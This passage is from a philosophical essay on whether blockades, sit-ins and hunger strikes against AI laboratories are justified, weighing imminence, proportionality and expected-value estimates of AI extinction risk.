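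Webster's standard may be too strict even for self-defence. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his captive on Friday, and the captive's only chance to escape by force comes on Monday. Surely the captive may use force on Monday, even though the killing is not yet imminent, because he will have no later chance to prevent it. Imminence matters largely because it is good evidence that no gentler means are left, and other evidence can sometimes show the same thing.

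Walzer's own standard is looser than Webster's. He lets a state strike first if its enemy plainly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. The frontier laboratories are preparing to build more powerful AI, but they don't intend harm, and how much waiting would increase the risk depends on the forecasts. The protesters' case lies somewhere between pre-emption and prevention, because the laboratories are already building the AI that the protesters fear, but nobody knows whether it will be dangerous when it works.

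A forecast can stand in for imminence only if it concerns the last chance to act. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI acquires some ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Stop AI puts the point of no return at when AI can invent better AI than the best human expert can. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues concerns a similar ability. The expert panel's 2050 forecast concerns office work, so it is a poor guide to when protest would become useless. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably will not.

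A forecast with such a wide spread is much weaker evidence than an army at the border. It may still be enough to justify a sit-in, since the tests are less strict for acts that do little harm, but barricading data centres for months would need better evidence.

The protesters' evidence of imminence has improved since they first claimed an emergency. In April 2025 Stop AI supported its claim with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would try to take over within five to twenty years. Twenty years is long enough to elect several presidents and negotiate a treaty. The people who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026 could point to METR's findings and to the company's own use of the word "imminently".

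### Emergencies that never end

Stop AI argues that nobody should risk being wrong about short timelines. That argument would have justified a blockade in 2024 and would justify one equally well in 2036, because it requires only that the danger *might* be close. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* complains that some AI researchers have been promoting powerful AI as imminent since 1956. If an emergency lasts for decades, a permission meant for exceptional cases becomes a permanent exemption from the last-resort test. Other movements that fear a disaster could claim the same exemption.

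The argument also sets no limit on escalation. If a sit-in fails and the deadline is a year closer, the same four premises seem to support something harsher. An incident at Stop AI shows how this pressure can affect a person. In November 2025 one of the group's founders, unhappy that it was softening its message, struck its new leader. According to the leader, the founder said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". He later apologised, and the group expelled him. After he disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, begged activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

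Activists can answer the objection by saying in advance what evidence would make them stop. Forecasters already test themselves in a similar way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. A protest group could publish its own indicators, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete or METR's next estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and promise to suspend blockades if these stayed below a stated level for a year.

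Callender has partly done this by publishing eight conditions for ending his fast. But most of them concern concessions, his health or his use of time, and none would end the fast because dangerous AI looked further off. Stop AI said that five uneventful years would be "fine", but that does not commit it to stopping after five years.

A missed date would be a poor condition by itself. Suppose that someone is evenly split between Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic's 2%. If the year passes without superintelligence, their confidence in Christiano's view should fall only from 50% to about 40%, because he also thought that outcome more likely than not. Measurements taken during the year would be better evidence, but AI companies hold some of the best ones, and Anthropic's redactions show how little outsiders may see.

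An expiry date would deal with part of this difficulty. Legislatures often make emergency powers lapse unless renewed, and a protest group could do the same with its permission to disrupt. Every six months, for example, its members would have to show from new public evidence that the danger was still close, that lawful reform was still too slow, and that their blockades had brought reform closer.

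## Which harms of a protest count, and on whom they fall

Even a blockade that passes the last-resort test may be disproportionate, because it does too much harm for the good we can expect from it. How much harm is too much depends partly on who suffers it. If a company is endangering everyone, delaying its work by an hour is easier to justify than delaying a nurse by an hour on her way to work.

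### Narrow and wide proportionality

Narrow proportionality, one of two forms of proportionality that McMahan distinguishes in *Proportionate Defense*, limits how much harm may be done to people whose own conduct has made them liable to some harm. If the only way to stop someone from pinching you viciously were to kill him, you would have to put up with the pinch.

Wide proportionality applies to harm done to people who have kept all their rights, such as bystanders. Harming them is justified only as the lesser evil, and must avert substantially more harm than it inflicts. In McMahan's deliberately artificial example, saving 100 innocent people could justify killing five others as a side effect, but not six. Killing five as a *means* of saving 100 would then clearly be disproportionate. It might be disproportionate even if it saved 300, but would be permissible if it saved 10,000.

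The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect also matters for minor harms. A courier who cannot get through a blocked laboratory door is delayed as a side effect of the protest, whereas protesters who block a road use the queue of delayed drivers to draw attention. Delaying the drivers for an hour therefore needs a stronger justification than delaying the courier for an hour.

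A protest may also harm someone more than they are liable to be harmed. Suppose that OpenAI is liable to lose an afternoon's work and a barricade makes it lose a month's. The extra loss is disproportionate in the narrow sense, but the protesters could still try to defend it as the lesser evil. McMahan calls this a combined justification. An act that is disproportionate in the wide sense has no similar defence, because harming a bystander is wrong if it is not the lesser evil.

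### Which goods and harms enter the sum

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka argues that some of a war's benefits, such as a boost to the economy, don't help justify it, but that nearly all of its harms count against it. By the same reasoning, extra sales at a café near a blockade would not help justify the blockade, but lost sales would count against it.

Some secondary goods do count. Hurka thinks that most people would have condemned a war fought only to end the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women. Once the Taliban had given another just cause by harbouring terrorists, ending that oppression also counted in the war's favour. Similarly, if the risk of extinction gives protesters an adequate reason to act, they may also count the good of helping to end lesser wrongs by the companies.

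Hurka and McMahan disagree about why other side benefits don't count. Suppose a blockade of a data centre cut its power use and so lowered the neighbours' electricity bills. Hurka suggests that economic goods count when they result from achieving the just cause, but not when they result only from the means. Savings from the blockade itself would then be irrelevant, while savings from a lasting halt to AI development might count. McMahan looks instead at who is responsible for the high bills. The owners can be liable to harm for the sake of lower bills only if they wrongfully drove the bills up. If a drought drove them up, the savings cannot be weighed against the harm to the owners.

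Harm to bystanders raises a question of fairness because the benefits usually go to other people. In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) allows that very large economic gains to some people might outweigh economic losses to others. He is more doubtful in *Proportionate Defense*, where he also thinks it unlikely that such gains could justify deaths or injuries. The clearest exception is when the gains compensate the same people who were harmed. For example, if an army destroys a warehouse whose owners are profiting greatly from the same war, those profits can offset their loss.

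### What disruption costs

The most obvious harm is lost working time. Stop AI chained OpenAI's door on a Saturday, when most offices have less work to lose. The November 2026 blockade of Anthropic lasted part of a Thursday. Researchers can often work from home, but cleaners and receptionists cannot.

Blocking an exit also creates a small risk of grave harm. People sitting in a doorway can get up if there is a fire, but somebody has to unlock or cut a chain. After the trial of Stop AI organiser Wynd Kaufmyn, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the notion that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office reported no injury and did not say whether anyone had been inside.

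Taxpayers bear the cost of police and courts. Kaufmyn's prosecution alone took up the time of an assistant district attorney, an investigator, two paralegals and a jury, as well as the officers who had gone to the scene. Staff may also be frightened, since they cannot easily tell a peaceful blockader from a dangerous one, and that fear counts as a harm even if the protesters mean well. Any loss of respect for the law is harder to measure, and a single sit-in probably adds little to it.

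A blockade also sets an example for causes that the protesters reject. Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, compares climate activists who locked themselves to a coal railway in Australia with anti-abortion activists who chained themselves together inside a clinic in Washington. Both groups relied on other people's unwillingness to injure them. Lai calls this moral blackmail when it forces people who were doing nothing wrong to choose between giving in and doing something wrong. On Lai's assumptions, the coal company was not morally blackmailed, because it already had a duty to stop shipping coal. But the anti-abortion activists believe the clinic had a similar duty to stop providing abortions, so a public that tolerates blockades by everyone who is sure of a cause will have to tolerate theirs.

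It is unclear how far organisers are responsible for what their imitators do. Hurka considers several rules under which another person's wrongful choice might reduce our responsibility for a bad result. Under one, the harm is discounted if the person who makes the choice is also the one who suffers, or if the choice only affects how much harm our act does. A copycat who attacks an office starts a new harmful process, so under that rule the attack would count fully against the original protest, to the extent that the protest caused it. Under other rules it would be discounted, and Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of them. Police time would not be discounted under any of the rules, because officers who clear a doorway are not acting wrongly.

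These costs vary a good deal between tactics:

| Tactic | Who bears most of the cost | How heavy it is | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted march | Drivers, residents, police | Short delays, usually with notice | Lost time cannot, but people can plan around it |
| Hunger strike | The striker | Light at first, grave after weeks | Mostly, if the striker stops early |
| Sit-in on company property | The company, its staff and visitors | Some hours of obstruction | Access returns when protesters leave |
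| Chained door | The same people, and anyone who needs the exit | Some hours, with a small risk to life | A chain can, a death cannot |
| Blocked public road | Commuters, local businesses, patients in ambulances | Minutes or hours for many people, with a small risk to life | Missed work sometimes, a death never |

A march with a permit can delay the same drivers as a road blockade, but the permit gives the authorities time to divert traffic and keep a route open for ambulances. Chaining an entrance shut interrupts work little more than a sit-in does, and protesters can easily avoid the extra danger by sitting in front of the entrance instead.

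### Companies, their staff and commuters

McMahan sets two main conditions for liability to defensive harm. A person's conduct must threaten unjustified harm to others, and the person must be morally responsible for the risk, which must have been reasonably foreseeable. Frontier laboratories have told investors about the danger, so they can hardly deny foreseeing it. They also cannot say that the people at risk agreed to bear it, the way a mountaineer accepts the risk of a fall. Their best defence is still the comparison with careful driving.

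McMahan makes necessity a condition of liability, so a company can be liable only to harm that is needed. If protesters could achieve as much from the sidewalk, blocking the company's door would wrong it, however reckless its research.

A blocked door also affects individual employees, whose responsibility for the research varies. Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, explains that philosophers usually judge liability by how much a person contributes to an injustice and how voluntarily they do so. Under strict thresholds, it might be that only executives and leading researchers are liable. Pasternak takes a broader view in her work on the police. She argues that officers who knowingly play their part in a force share liability for its wrongs, even if they oppose its policies, because people who choose to act together should share the burdens of the group's actions.

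On that view, a cook in a laboratory's canteen would be liable too. Pasternak says each member's burden should match their part in the group, which would make the cook liable to very little. But blocking the laboratory's door may well burden the cook more than the chief executive, because a cook paid by the hour loses wages while the chief executive works from home.

Lim also wants resistance to interfere with the activities that cause the injustice. He discusses activists who trespassed at the home of an official responsible for separating immigrant children from their families. The official was a legitimate target, but he may still have had a right to quiet enjoyment of his home. A sit-in at a laboratory fits Lim's condition better than a crowd outside an engineer's home at night, because the sit-in interrupts the work that the protesters oppose, while the crowd mainly disturbs her sleep.

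Commuters are in a different position, because they do not build AI and cannot order anyone to stop. Lai thinks that climate activists who block a highway appear to commit moral blackmail against the drivers, who must either wait or risk running someone over. A possible defence is that bystanders may already have a duty to listen to a good-faith protest and press the government to act, so the blockade only adds to their reasons for doing so. But drivers who have already listened may not have this duty, and it may not be owed to protesters who have been careless with the evidence. Since most Americans already want more regulation of AI, many drivers in a blocked street would agree with at least part of the message.

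Lai and Lim (2023), in *Environmental activism and the fairness of costs argument for uncivil disobedience*, examine the idea that everyone should bear a fair share of the burdens of tackling injustice. Even if commuters should bear a share, a road blockade is a poor way to impose it, because the burden falls on whoever happens to be driving there that morning.

Protesters could reply that the drivers benefit too, since they would also die in a catastrophe. Suppose a driver with 40 years left to live loses 20 minutes to a blockade. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, so the blockade would have to lower her chance of dying in an imminent catastrophe by about one in a million to make up for the delay. If it lowered that chance by one in a billion, she would gain little more than a second of expected life. The protesters would then have to justify nearly all of her delay by the good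 they did for other people.

### Property and persons

Pasternak's book, *No Justice, No Peace*, ranks the harms of a violent protest by what the protesters damage. She thinks a protest is most likely to be permissible if it damages only public property. Damage to private property is worse, though less so if the owners wrongfully contributed to the injustice. Bodily harm is the most serious, and protesters should avoid severely injuring even police officers. One reason for the ranking is that the state can compensate people for lost property and spread the cost through taxes. Another is that ordinary citizens take too small a part in the state's wrongs to be liable to bodily harm.

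Treating damage to public property as a less serious harm is open to question. Burning down a library most harms people who cannot afford to buy books, and compensation may come late or never. Pasternak accepts this, but argues that citizens must bear some of the burden of resisting injustice because they take part in the state that commits it. That argument is persuasive only if a small and partly involuntary role in the state is enough to create such a duty.

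Her ranking also depends on the state being the wrongdoer. The AI protesters accuse private companies, so her reasons suggest a different ranking for their protests. A scratch on OpenAI's door would be easier to justify than equal damage to a bus shelter, because the shelter belongs to the public and most of the public isn't building AI, though injuring a guard would still be worse than either.

### Harm to oneself

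The historian Nayan Shah says in AJ+'s *Starving for Justice* that hunger strikes "don't cause material harm to an adversary". The striker suffers most of the harm, and does so by choice. McMahan lists free consent, separately from liability, as a justification for harm, so Elliot Callender does not wrong himself by fasting outside Anthropic.

Harm to a hunger striker still counts. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that a state must include harm to its own soldiers when it judges whether a war is proportionate. By the same reasoning, a protest movement should count harm to its own members. Some of that harm may continue after the fast ends. *The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas, 2023) cites a French study of prison hunger strikes in which about nine in ten strikers received no help when they began eating again, despite a high risk of complications. *Ethical challenges in health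 care during collective hunger strikes in public or occupied spaces* (Haselwarter, 2024) notes that public fasts can also create moral dilemmas for health workers.

Some people call hunger strikes coercive because the striker threatens to starve in order to pressure someone else. Gandhi thought that the suffragettes and Irish republicans who starved themselves in British prisons were close to blackmailing the authorities, and he contrasted this with his own fasts, which he regarded as appeals to his fellow Indians. Delmas agrees that hunger strikes are coercive, and even describes them as self-directed violence, but does not think this makes them wrong. She defends them as a means of redress for prisoners, who have few others, but Callender can still lobby, publish and march.

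Lai (2026) argues in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance* that when strikers are resisting injustice, their target may share responsibility for harm they suffer. This can happen if unjust conditions make it unreasonably hard for the strikers to look after themselves, or if the target already had a duty to do what they demand. A mere threat cannot make someone else responsible for your welfare, Lai argues. For example, if a stranger threatened to shoot himself unless you gave him $20 and you refused, most people would not blame you for his death.

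Callender can end his fast at any time, so Anthropic's responsibility would depend mainly on whether it already had a duty to meet one of his demands, such as putting a warning on its products. A company that believes its technology might be catastrophic may well have a duty to warn its customers, though it is less clear that it must use Callender's wording. His promise to stop if his health falls below set limits also makes the fast less coercive, because Anthropic can expect him to end it before he dies.

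### Adding up small harms

A very small harm seems to need very little justification when it comes from an afternoon's sit-in on a company's steps, but this is less clear for the hundredth sit-in. One of McMahan's examples suggests why. A man presses a button that gives his enemy a barely noticeable pain for several hours. At the same time, 999 other people do the same to the same victim. Together they torture the victim, though each of them causes only a tiny harm.

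McMahan asks what a defender may do to the people pressing the buttons in this case. Some philosophers would allow the victim to kill all 1,000 of them if nothing less would prevent the torture. McMahan tentatively disagrees, because each person contributes so little. If he is right, an engineer who adds a tiny part to the danger from AI is liable to only a little harm, which might include losing an afternoon.

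Small harms from protests add up most clearly when the same people suffer them. If protesters blockade 100 companies once each, the receptionist at each company loses an afternoon, but if they blockade one company 100 times, its receptionist loses 100 afternoons and perhaps her job. A road blockade that delays 10,000 drivers by 20 minutes each wastes more than 3,300 hours in total, or about 139 days, but that is far less bad than locking up one person for 139 days, since no driver loses more than 20 minutes.

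A risk of death remains serious even when it is spread out, because somebody loses a whole life if it comes true. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each blockade with a chained exit has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a death. A thousand such blockades would then have about a 1% chance of causing at least one. Stop AI hopes to barricade offices and data centres repeatedly, so it has a strong reason to keep every exit usable, even if the danger on any one day is negligible.

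The good that protests do can add up too. If 1,000 blockades did 1,000 times as much good as one, and the harm grew at the same rate, the campaign would be as proportionate as a single blockade. The balance gets worse if the same staff suffer each time or if reporters stop coming after the tenth blockade. Organisers should therefore ask how much good and harm the next blockade would add, taking into account the harm that earlier ones have already done to the same people.

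Protests by other movements also add to the total harm. If 250 groups each blocked the same road on a different morning of the year, commuters would face a blockade on almost every working day, even though each group had delayed them only once. This is one reason Rawls demands that groups with equally good cases take account of one another. Blocking a laboratory's entrance adds less to this problem than blocking a highway, because far fewer movements have a reason to block a laboratory.

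## Proportionality when the harm is catastrophic but uncertain

An afternoon's delay is trivial next to human extinction, so a blockade that made extinction even slightly less likely could easily be proportionate. But AI may never cause a catastrophe, and one blockade can change the odds only minutely, if it changes them at all. Defenders of disruption can allow for both doubts by multiplying:

expected lives saved = p × N × s

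Here p is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, N is the number of people it would kill, and s is the share of the risk that the protest removes. The argument then runs:

1. An act is proportionate if we can expect it to prevent sufficiently more harm than it does.
2. There is a real chance that AI will kill everyone.
3. A blockade removes some share of that chance.
4. With billions of lives at stake, even a minute share is worth several lives.
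5. Several lives are worth far more than an afternoon's obstruction.
6. So the blockade is proportionate.

People mostly argue about the second premise, but the third is much weaker.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They worded the question in three ways, and each researcher saw at most one version.

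| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as likely. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and only 15% of the people they contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question and reports critics' complaint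 that such speculation distracts from harms AI already does.

The researchers also disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers to the broadest question running from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Someone who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean in the formula, while someone who suspects that the extreme answers were careless has reason to prefer the median. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread. He thinks the models probably reproduce what people have written, including these surveys, so their agreement adds little new evidence.

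In a more recent survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people but could leave most of humanity alive, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. They also exclude scenarios in which AI takes control without killing many people.

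People who seek out the subject tend to give higher estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted the 2023 question, adding a remark about AI development going "unimpeded", but much of the gap probably arose because worried people chose to attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly finds that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are the least concerned. This could be because studying the danger makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned choose to study it.

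Some of the people building AI are worried too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though he called the risk from current models low (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

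Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering contains no such number. Its warning of existential risk only repeats concerns raised by people inside and outside the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Elsewhere, Anthropic was more direct, telling investors that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

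The filing is poor evidence of how large the risk is. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which would lead them to overstate the risk. But they also want to sell shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down.

### Working the sum

A figure of 10% is higher than most of the researchers' medians, lower than their means and at the bottom of Amodei's range. Suppose, then, that p is 10%, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that a blockade removes one hundred-millionth of the risk. The expected saving is

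0.1 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 8 lives.

The blockade's harm is tiny by comparison. If 100 people each lose two and a half hours, the total is 250 hours, less than a thousandth of 40 years of life. Even if the good had to be 20 times the harm, as in Jeff McMahan's example of saving 100 people while five die, the blockade would easily pass the proportionality test.

N is open to dispute. It would be lower if disempowerment left billions of people alive, and enormously higher if it included the future generations who would never be born.

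But suppose the blockade is 60% likely to backfire and add the same amount to the risk. The sum becomes

(0.4 × 8) − (0.6 × 8) = −1.6,

an expected loss of 1.6 lives. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the danger, leaving out the small harm of the obstruction itself.

| Probability of catastrophe | 40% likely to backfire | 50% likely to backfire | 60% likely to backfire |
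|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 lives saved | 0 | 0.16 lives lost |
| 10% | 1.6 lives saved | 0 | 1.6 lives lost |
| 50% | 8 lives saved | 0 | 8 lives lost |

Raising the probability of catastrophe makes the gains and losses bigger, but never turns a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ fiftyfold should therefore reach the same verdict on the blockade if they agree about its effects. The exception is someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely. With a 40% chance of backfiring, the blockade becomes disproportionate once the probability of catastrophe drops below about one in 1,100, because the expected good is then less than 20 times the harm.

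The size of a backfire matters as well as its likelihood. If the blockade is 60% likely to help, but a backfire would do twice as much harm as success would prevent, the result is again an expected loss of 1.6 lives.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists several ways that pushing for a pause could make matters worse. AI's supporters might push back, and leading companies might close ranks to play down the risk. Some campaigners might become violent, which could polarise opinion until nobody can pass careful laws. If the warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens for a while, people may stop listening to those who gave them. Bostrom grants that a failed push for a pause might also do good, for instance by winning more money for safety research.

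Nobody can measure which of these effects is larger for a given blockade. A one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction cannot be detected, and we cannot rerun history without the blockade to compare. Studies of how the public reacted to other movements can help, but they measure opinions and votes rather than the chance of extinction.

Under the evidence-relative standard, protesters need some positive reason to think that the blockade is likelier to help than to harm, so this ignorance does not help them. If they treat the two outcomes as equally likely, the expected saving is zero and only the lost afternoon remains. If they refuse to give any probability, they cannot claim that the good exceeds the harm.

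### Whether the sum proves too much

Suppose someone believes that an attack killing one person would remove a hundred-thousandth of the risk. On the same figures, it would save 8,000 lives on average. McMahan thinks that killing five innocent people as a means would be permissible if it saved 10,000, a ratio of 2,000 to one. The attacker could claim a better ratio, 8,000 to one. Stop AI and nearly everyone else would condemn the attack, so a formula that permits it must be wrong or incomplete. Anyone who uses that formula to defend a sit-in has to explain why it doesn't also justify the attack.

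They might answer that violence is very likely to backfire, so its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit. That is probably true, but it makes the wrongness of killing depend on a forecast. This argument could not dissuade someone who was sure that his attack would succeed, and people with that certainty most need a rule against killing.

A better view is that there are limits on what we may do to people, whatever the stakes. On an absolute version, no expected benefit could justify killing an innocent person. On a more moderate version, a large enough benefit could, but a one-in-a-million chance of one is not enough. Both versions let protesters weigh costs and benefits when the harm is slight, such as briefly blocking a door, since hardly anyone thinks people have an absolute right not to be inconvenienced in that way. Sabotaging a data centre, or barricading one for months, is a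 harder case because it does serious harm without killing anyone. Defenders of limits would have to say whether those limits rule it out or allow the harm to be weighed against the expected benefit.

Another answer is that we should not let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes govern our decisions. Philosophers call the problem with doing so Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Surely Pascal should keep his wallet, but however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

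In the example, one blockade has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, although the chance of a catastrophe is not tiny on most of the estimates above. If protesters had to ignore every probability below one in a million, they could not count the eight lives.

But that rule has awkward results. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that a vote in the 2008 US presidential election had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the result, yet it seems reasonable to vote for the sake of the result. If a hundred million acts could together remove the whole risk, and everyone ignored their own contribution as negligible, nobody would act. Voters do have good evidence of how votes add up to a result, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word. A blockade falls between the two, because publicity could plausibly lead to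 legislation, but nobody has evidence that one blockade removes a hundred-millionth of the risk rather than a thousandth of that amount or nothing.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would not restrain a violent fanatic either, because fanatics seldom believe that their own chance of success is tiny.

In his work on "subjective proportionality", the philosopher Patrick Tomlin argues that people who act under uncertainty should not simply compare the harm they expect to inflict with the harm they expect to prevent. Suppose an attacker is certain to break your finger unless you break his. A stranger is almost certainly harmless, but there is a minute chance that he is about to kill you, so small that the expected harm to you is no greater than a broken finger. Breaking the attacker's finger seems proportionate, but breaking the stranger's would almost certainly injure someone who was never going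 to hurt you, a difference that comparing expected harms can miss.

Similar reasoning separates sit-ins from violence. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the company would not have caused one, so an attack on its staff would very probably kill people who were no threat to anyone. A company that loses an afternoon's work has much less to complain about, even if its technology turns out to be safe, because it exposed everyone to the risk in the meantime. Protesters can therefore accept that the formula would justify too much without giving up sit-ins, though they still need a reason to think that a sit-in reduces the risk.

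### Precaution on both sides

Protesters sometimes say that when the stakes are this high, society should be cautious. Governments adopted a modest version of that idea in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The expected-harm formula is already consistent with this principle, because it gives weight to a 10% chance of catastrophe even without proof. But the principle covers only cost-effective measures, and it doesn't settle whether a blockade is one.

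A stricter version of the precautionary principle forbids a dangerous activity until those who want to do it have shown that it is safe. No frontier laboratory could show this for superintelligence, but neither could protesters show it for a blockade, which might shift AI development towards a more reckless company or a secret military programme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

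Some defenders of precaution reply with maximin, the rule that we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin might justify a worldwide halt over an unrestrained race, but it gives no reason to prefer either blocking a door or staying at home, because the worst outcome is human extinction in both cases. A blockade could change only the probability of extinction, and maximin takes no account of probabilities.

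### The harm of delay

Playing safe may also mean not making sick people wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that a superintelligence could cure ageing and bring everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, people alive today can expect to live longer with it than without it whenever

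(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%.

The calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's more realistic models allow safety research to reduce the risk over time, so waiting brings benefits as well as deaths. The best delay in these models is usually a few years at most. In many cases it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. Never launching is the best option in the models only if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. Stop AI believes both of those things, but the models don't support a permanent ban if the risk is 10%.

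The case for accepting a risk as high as 97% depends heavily on the hope of living for 1,400 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives more modest forecasts, collected from its panel in June and July 2026. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and 85 if it progressed slowly. The forecasts also put deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 about 1.1 million lower with rapid progress. If success added only ten years to the 40 that the average person has left, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 20%. That is still above most of the researchers' estimates, but below those of the Harvard audience.

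Protesters who want to slow AI down should include these losses in their calculation. If successfully developed superintelligence would prevent nearly all the deaths that Bostrom counts, each second of worldwide delay leads to about two more deaths. A delay of about four seconds would then offset the benefit of a protest that saved eight lives by lowering the risk. If we count only the panel's figure for the three diseases, the delay would have to be nearly four minutes. But the protest may cause no such deaths if rival laboratories carry on while one is blocked, or if it leads to better safety testing without any delay.

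Bostrom bases his conclusion only on the interests of people alive today, and in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that a full verdict would have to include other important factors. Future generations are one such factor, and in earlier work he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays lowered the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the new paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

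The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because the public has not agreed to the risk as a surgeon's patient has. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, since the old and the sick have more reason to take the risk than the young and healthy. But a halt has the same problem, because protesters would be imposing the delay without the consent of dying patients who would gladly take the risk.

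### When the most alarmed person decides

Even if every activist makes this calculation honestly, activists as a group may disrupt too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects the others. If each acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one person is enough to take it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) begins by comparing this to an auction, whose winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

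Suppose that a certain blockade would do slightly more harm than good, and that 20 groups are each able to carry it out. Each group judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the blockade would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If only one group had been able to act, the chance would have been 10%.

The people who act will tend to be the most alarmed, since a high estimate of the danger makes any chance of reducing it seem worth taking. They will also tend to be the most confident that blockades work. Overestimating a blockade's effectiveness is the more damaging mistake because it can make an expected loss look like a gain, while overestimating the danger only makes the stakes look larger.

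Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. Groups considering the same step could discuss it and decide together, each could revise its own estimate after learning what the others think, or all could defer to an agreed rule or institution. PauseAI and ControlAI share much of Stop AI's fear and have chosen to keep to the law, so under any of these approaches Stop AI should take their choice seriously. Their choice is weaker evidence against lawbreaking if they made it mainly to protect their own access to lawmakers, because they could still think that someone else's blockade would help.

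Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without wide consent usually does more good than harm. The Freedom Riders carried on after the US attorney general, Robert Kennedy, asked for a cooling-off period, and few people now wish they had deferred. Reformers often begin as a minority, so a strict principle of conformity would have required many of them not to act.

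The protesters can also apply the argument to the laboratories. If several companies can build a superintelligence, the one most confident that it is safe will probably build it first, and if that company is wrong, everyone could die. That is a good reason for governments to take the decision away from individual companies. It does not show that a small group should decide on its own how to stop them, because the group could make the same error.

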